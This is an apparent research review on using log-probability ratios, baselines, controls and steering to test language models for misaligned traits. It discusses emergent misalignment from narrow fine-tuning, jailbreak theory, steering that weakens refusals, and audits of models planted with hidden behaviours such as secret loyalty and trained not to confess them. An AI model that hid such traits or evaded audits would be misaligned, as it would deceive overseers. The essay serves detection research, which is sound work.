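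Each of Nadaf's test questions came with a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length. The main measure was the log-probability of the whole misaligned answer minus that of the whole aligned one, averaged over the questions. Both kinds of fine-tuning raised this log-ratio, so someone who had tested only the insecure-code models would have attributed the rise to the insecure code.

Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would move this log-ratio on 75 groups of prompts. Insecure code raised it more than educational code in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the increase the two shared. For steps of equal length, harmless chat data raised it more than insecure code did. Nadaf did not establish why training on real text has this effect.

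The models' free-form answers did not match the expected order either. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. The insecure-code models gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational models gave them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

A good baseline model has the same starting point, topic, format and number of training steps as the suspect model, and differs only in the suspected feature. One such model helps, but it takes several to learn how much harmless models vary.

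### Control tokens and control behaviours

Suppose A is "poison", B is "water", and the latest training data were about medicine. If the log-ratio of "poison" to "water" rose by 2 nats and that of "medicine" to "water" rose by 1.9, nearly all of the rise is due to the topic of medicine. The evaluator should also include words that are about as rare as "poison" but unrelated to medicine, in case the training made the model less confident and raised the probability of rare words in general.

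With 99 control words, the chance of "poison" rising more than all of them by luck is one in a hundred, provided that "poison" would otherwise be no more likely than the others to rise most. The evaluator has to choose the word before looking at the results, because token entanglement and chance will always make some word rise most.

Another way to control for frequency is to measure the same words under opposite prompts. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the log-probabilities of words in Google's Gemma models under a "best" prompt and a "worst" prompt. Words such as "The" and "A" ranked high in many of the resulting lists. Subtracting the "worst" log-probabilities from the "best" ones cancels whatever raises a word's probability under both prompts, and in the newer and larger models the resulting order began to resemble a scale from "Love" to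 "Despair". The comparison was informal, but it supports interpreting differences in log-probability rather than raw values.

Whole behaviours need controls too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined how adding a vector to a model's hidden states changes behaviours the vector wasn't meant to affect. How far a behaviour moved depended largely on the behaviour itself. Some behaviours therefore move easily whatever one does to the model, and a large shift in one of them is weaker evidence than the same shift in a behaviour that rarely moves.

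### Paraphrases and sampled answers

A ratio from one prompt may depend on how that prompt happens to be worded. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of items using fifty different prompts. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to favour whichever item came first, while prompts with a remark in parentheses may have favoured the second, at least when the items were words. An evaluator who used only commands could mistake this order effect for a preference.

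Paraphrases test whether a ratio holds when the wording changes, but not whether it predicts the model's behavior. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on reckless financial tips and one on bad recommendations about extreme sports. They measured how much training changed the difference in mean log-probability per token between a misaligned answer and an aligned one. They also had the models answer 168 other prompts freely, eight times each.

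| Training data | Change in the score on ten validation prompts | Misaligned free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.290 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 0.296 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 0.290 | 27.3% |

The score correctly rose for all three models. The financial model misbehaved over a quarter more often than the others, but its score barely differed from theirs. Haseeb and Tahir say that the score doesn't directly estimate how often a model gives misaligned answers. The medical model had written all the fixed answers, which may have affected the comparison.

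A ratio can predict differences between prompts without predicting differences between models. Nadaf's first-step calculation predicted which prompts would show the largest rise in the log-ratio after further training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the log-ratio did not predict that the educational models would give more misaligned answers than the insecure-code models. To learn about dispositions, an evaluator has to compare several models and check whether those with higher ratios show more of the behaviour.

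Counting sampled answers is useful only where the behaviour is fairly common. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated the probabilities of ratings from 0 to 5 from log-probabilities and compared them with 50 sampled answers per question. With 50 samples, a rating with a probability of 1% has only a 39% chance of appearing. A thousand samples would produce it about ten times, which is enough for a rough comparison. Applying the relation between calculated probabilities and sampled frequencies to one-in-a-million answers would still be an extrapolation.

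Some disagreement between ratios and samples is unavoidable. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how models misgender people, shows that when a model samples its words, the lowest possible rate of disagreement depends on the probability of the most likely next token. If a model gives one pronoun 60% and another 40%, a test that records only the more likely pronoun will disagree with 40% of the samples. Comparing the observed rate of disagreement with the predicted rate accounts for this.

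A larger mismatch may mean that the two tests measure different things. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested models' grasp of a point of English meaning. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking the model to choose between sentences worked much better than comparing the sentences' probabilities. The study suggests that the two methods may be like testing comprehension and production in people. If so, an evaluator should test choices for an agent that picks actions from a menu and written output for a chatbot.

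### How much are twenty prompts worth?

The controls matter because the strength of the evidence depends on how much harmless models vary. A likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the probability of an observation if the model has the trait, divided by its probability if the model doesn't.

Take some invented numbers. On one prompt, harmless training shifts the log-ratio of A to B by an average of 0 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.5. In models with the trait, the average shift is 2, with the same standard deviation. Both follow bell curves. The evaluator observes a shift of exactly 2, so

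likelihood ratio = exp(2² / (2 × 1.5²)) = exp(0.89) ≈ 2.4.

If one model in a hundred has the trait, this raises the probability that the model in question has it from 1% to 2.4%.

Suppose the evaluator uses twenty prompts and the average shift is again 2. If the prompts are independent, the exponents add, and the likelihood ratio is exp(20 × 0.89), or about 53 million. Even with a prior of 1%, the trait would be practically certain.

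But the prompts all test the same model, and the model uses the same unembedding rows for A and B in every context. If harmless training happens to lengthen A's row, A may rise on many prompts at once. With a correlation of ρ between prompts, the variance of the average over n prompts is

1.5² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n.

For twenty prompts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.18, and the likelihood ratio is exp(4 / 2.36), or about 5.4. The probability of the trait rises to only about 5%. The twenty prompts provide as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. A million prompts would raise the likelihood ratio only to 5.9.

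Half of the variance in this example is common to all the prompts, so adding more prompts can't reduce that half, but control tokens can help. The evaluator could subtract the shift of a control pair that varies just as much and isn't affected by the trait.

| Correlation between the two pairs' common parts | Likelihood ratio from twenty prompts |
|---|---|
| No control pair | 5.4 |
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 35 |
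| 1 | 53 million |

A good control pair makes the evidence much stronger, while a badly chosen one adds noise and weakens it. The figure of 53 million also relies on the bell curve being exact far from its centre, which is unrealistic.

The baseline matters just as much. If harmless fine-tuning usually raises the log-ratio by 1 nat, as it might if it resembles Nadaf's educational code, a shift of 2 nats is much weaker evidence. With twenty correlated prompts and no control pair, the likelihood ratio then falls from 5.4 to 1.5.

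### Every string has a positive probability

The softmax gives every string, including every harmful one, a positive probability in every language model. Finding a positive probability of harm is therefore not evidence about a particular model. Harmless and harmful models are equally certain to produce this result, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Evaluators can use the size of a probability and how it changes as evidence, because both differ between models. A probability of 10⁻⁷ for a harmful word is unremarkable by itself, but it needs an explanation if twenty harmless models trained in the same way all give the word about 10⁻¹².

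Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to go further. They summarise their main theorem as showing that if a model has any finite probability of a behaviour, some prompt can bring the behaviour out. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one:

model = α × bad component + (1 − α) × good component.

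After the model reads a prompt, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × (bad component's probability of the prompt) / (good component's probability of the prompt).

A prompt that suits the bad component better raises these odds. If each sentence multiplies them by a factor of about exp(β), they grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. The theorem says that some prompt of

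(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β sentences

brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of a chosen bad level, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives lengths from about one sentence to seven. The estimates are rough, because nobody can extract the bad component from a real model. They used a separately fine-tuned model in its place.

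Besides a positive probability, the proof requires the bad component to behave badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A model could behave perfectly except for writing a random token once in a billion steps. Every harmful sentence would then have a positive probability, but after one harmful sentence, another would be no likelier than before, because the slips are random and the model has no bad component for a prompt to bring out.

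An evaluator could measure the log-ratio of bad to good continuations after one, two and three sentences of bad text. Steady growth would be evidence of something like a bad component, while a flat ratio would look more like random slips. The evaluator would also need to run the test on harmless models, because any good language model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began.

A smaller α doesn't necessarily make a model safer either. Wolf and colleagues found that β in a model without safety training was about a fifth of its value in the chat version. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour less likely at first but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

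Later theoretical work puts more emphasis on the size of the probability. *Mission Impossible* (2024) counts a harmful response as available only if its probability exceeds a threshold p, since an attacker needs about 1/p attempts to get a response with probability p. At A's probability, that means about 9 million attempts. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) again assumes a harmful mode that safety training never quite removes, but in its analysis an attack's success depends on this mode's weight after the model reads the context.

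A rise of 2 nats in the log ratio of A to B multiplies the ratio by 7.4. If B's probability doesn't change, A goes from one draw in 9 million to one in 1.2 million, so the model is still very unlikely to write it. Even a large ratio may have no meaning if training never determined which of two tokens should be more likely, as with "GoldMagikarp" and "RandomRedditor".

### Does a forced tendency belong to the model?

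Evaluators often see a rare behaviour only after they add a large bias, write the start of the model's answer or change its hidden state. Researchers disagree about whether these interventions reveal a tendency the model already had or create a new one.

Nadaf provides some of the best evidence for attributing the tendency to the model. The original Qwen model read the same text twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences between its hidden states defined a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the model without fine-tuning eventually made 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing.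 The intervention seems to have used a structure that the model already had.

Steering also can't produce every behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering shifts traits such as sycophancy fairly easily but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular public figure. This difference would be hard to explain if the added vector contained the whole behaviour.

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering even in a random direction can raise the rate at which models comply with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. A random vector contains no information about harm, so it probably damages the model's ability to refuse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy or with features related to scheming produced similar increases in signs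 that the model knew it was being tested. Anyone who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was responsible.

Steering can also mainly affect outputs other than the ones it targets. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering meant to suppress social stereotypes did so in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the overall scores did not show this.

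The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity every time anyone tested it, even though it is dead without the device. One response is to specify the disposition more precisely. A steered model may well be disposed to give bad answers when someone adds this vector to its hidden states, but not when someone merely asks. Both sides could accept that description and still disagree about which disposition an evaluator should worry about. The answer depends on whether anything in real use has the same effect as the vector.

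Applying the same intervention to a model that lacks the suspect training can settle part of the dispute. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) did this with system prompts. The researchers gave models training meant to link two behaviours, then used prompts that asked for one and didn't mention the other. The unmentioned behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. The same prompts produced it in 0% of answers from the model without that training, so the prompts alone can't explain the result.

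It also helps to compare how strong an intervention each model needs to raise A's probability to, say, 10%, if the intervention is a vector added in an earlier layer. The rest of the network processes that vector, so the strength needed can provide information that the original ratio doesn't. Comparing logit biases adds nothing new, because the bias needed is the log-odds of 10% minus A's original log-odds, which depends only on A's original probability.

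*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests what happens in those later layers. The researchers trained models to keep a written record of a changing state, such as a running total, under known rules. They then altered the model's internal representation of one written state without altering the text. The model applied the next rule to the altered state, and its answer changed to match when the rule changed. This shows the model was calculating with the new value, and the edit hadn't simply made one particular output more likely. The researchers caution that not every successful intervention works this way.

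Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by removing a behaviour that a model already shows. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) with those from the original model. On nine prompts, the financial model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing the same number of random heads in the same layers left the average at 55.3%, and the chosen replacement didn't make the answers less coherent. The model gave misaligned answers before the intervention, so the intervention can't have created the tendency. When a behaviour is extremely unlikely, there is usually nothing to remove, so evaluators resort to forcing it.

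### Models with planted traits

To find out how well these methods work, researchers need models whose traits they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. Each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator then questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

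With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue. The tool closest to reading token ratios was the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from an earlier layer to see which tokens they make likely. It gave little benefit on any type of model. The tools differed in how they presented their results, so this isn't a direct test of tail ratios, but it shows that access to internal numbers doesn't guarantee a better audit.

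The best tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted a trait. It succeeded in over 80% of runs when they trained a model on documents describing its behaviour. When they used example conversations instead, the tool's advantage was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger kind of training against confession.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to be cautious about such tests. They examined 33 models with planted traits, including false beliefs about cakes and a love of cats. They ran each model and its predecessor on random web text, averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states over the first few tokens, and converted this average into tokens. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the planted trait, even though the web text had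 nothing to do with it.

An AI investigator with this information identified at least the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator without it, which could ask up to 50 questions, did so for 39%.

These traces could directly affect log-ratios. If training shifts the final hidden state by the same vector in every context, the log-ratio of A to B changes by the same amount everywhere, including where the trait is irrelevant. A model trained on cake documents would rank "culinary" higher even in a text about tax law. The ratio would indicate what the training data were about, but it would be poor evidence of what the model is inclined to do when someone asks about tax.

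Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, because every training example is about the same subject. Broad fine-tuning, like that used to produce chat models, left few or no traces. Mixing in even one ordinary document for every ten about the planted trait made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general subject, though some models also learned the planted facts less well.

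Narrow training leaves traces on ordinary web text, and this affects earlier results on low-probability tokens. Brzozowski and colleagues amplified models with false beliefs about cakes and the Kansas abortion vote, and Minder and colleagues included both among the planted facts they tested. Kocher and colleagues found "Kotlin" and "chocolate" by comparing logits on ordinary web text. Both methods may work less well on a trait that a model learned from a small part of a large, varied training run, as a commercial model probably would.

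A fairer test would plant traits using mixed data and include harmless models with equally narrow training. Without harmless models, researchers can measure how often a method detects a trait but not how often it raises a false alarm. If a method flagged 90% of the models with planted traits and 60% of the harmless ones, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.
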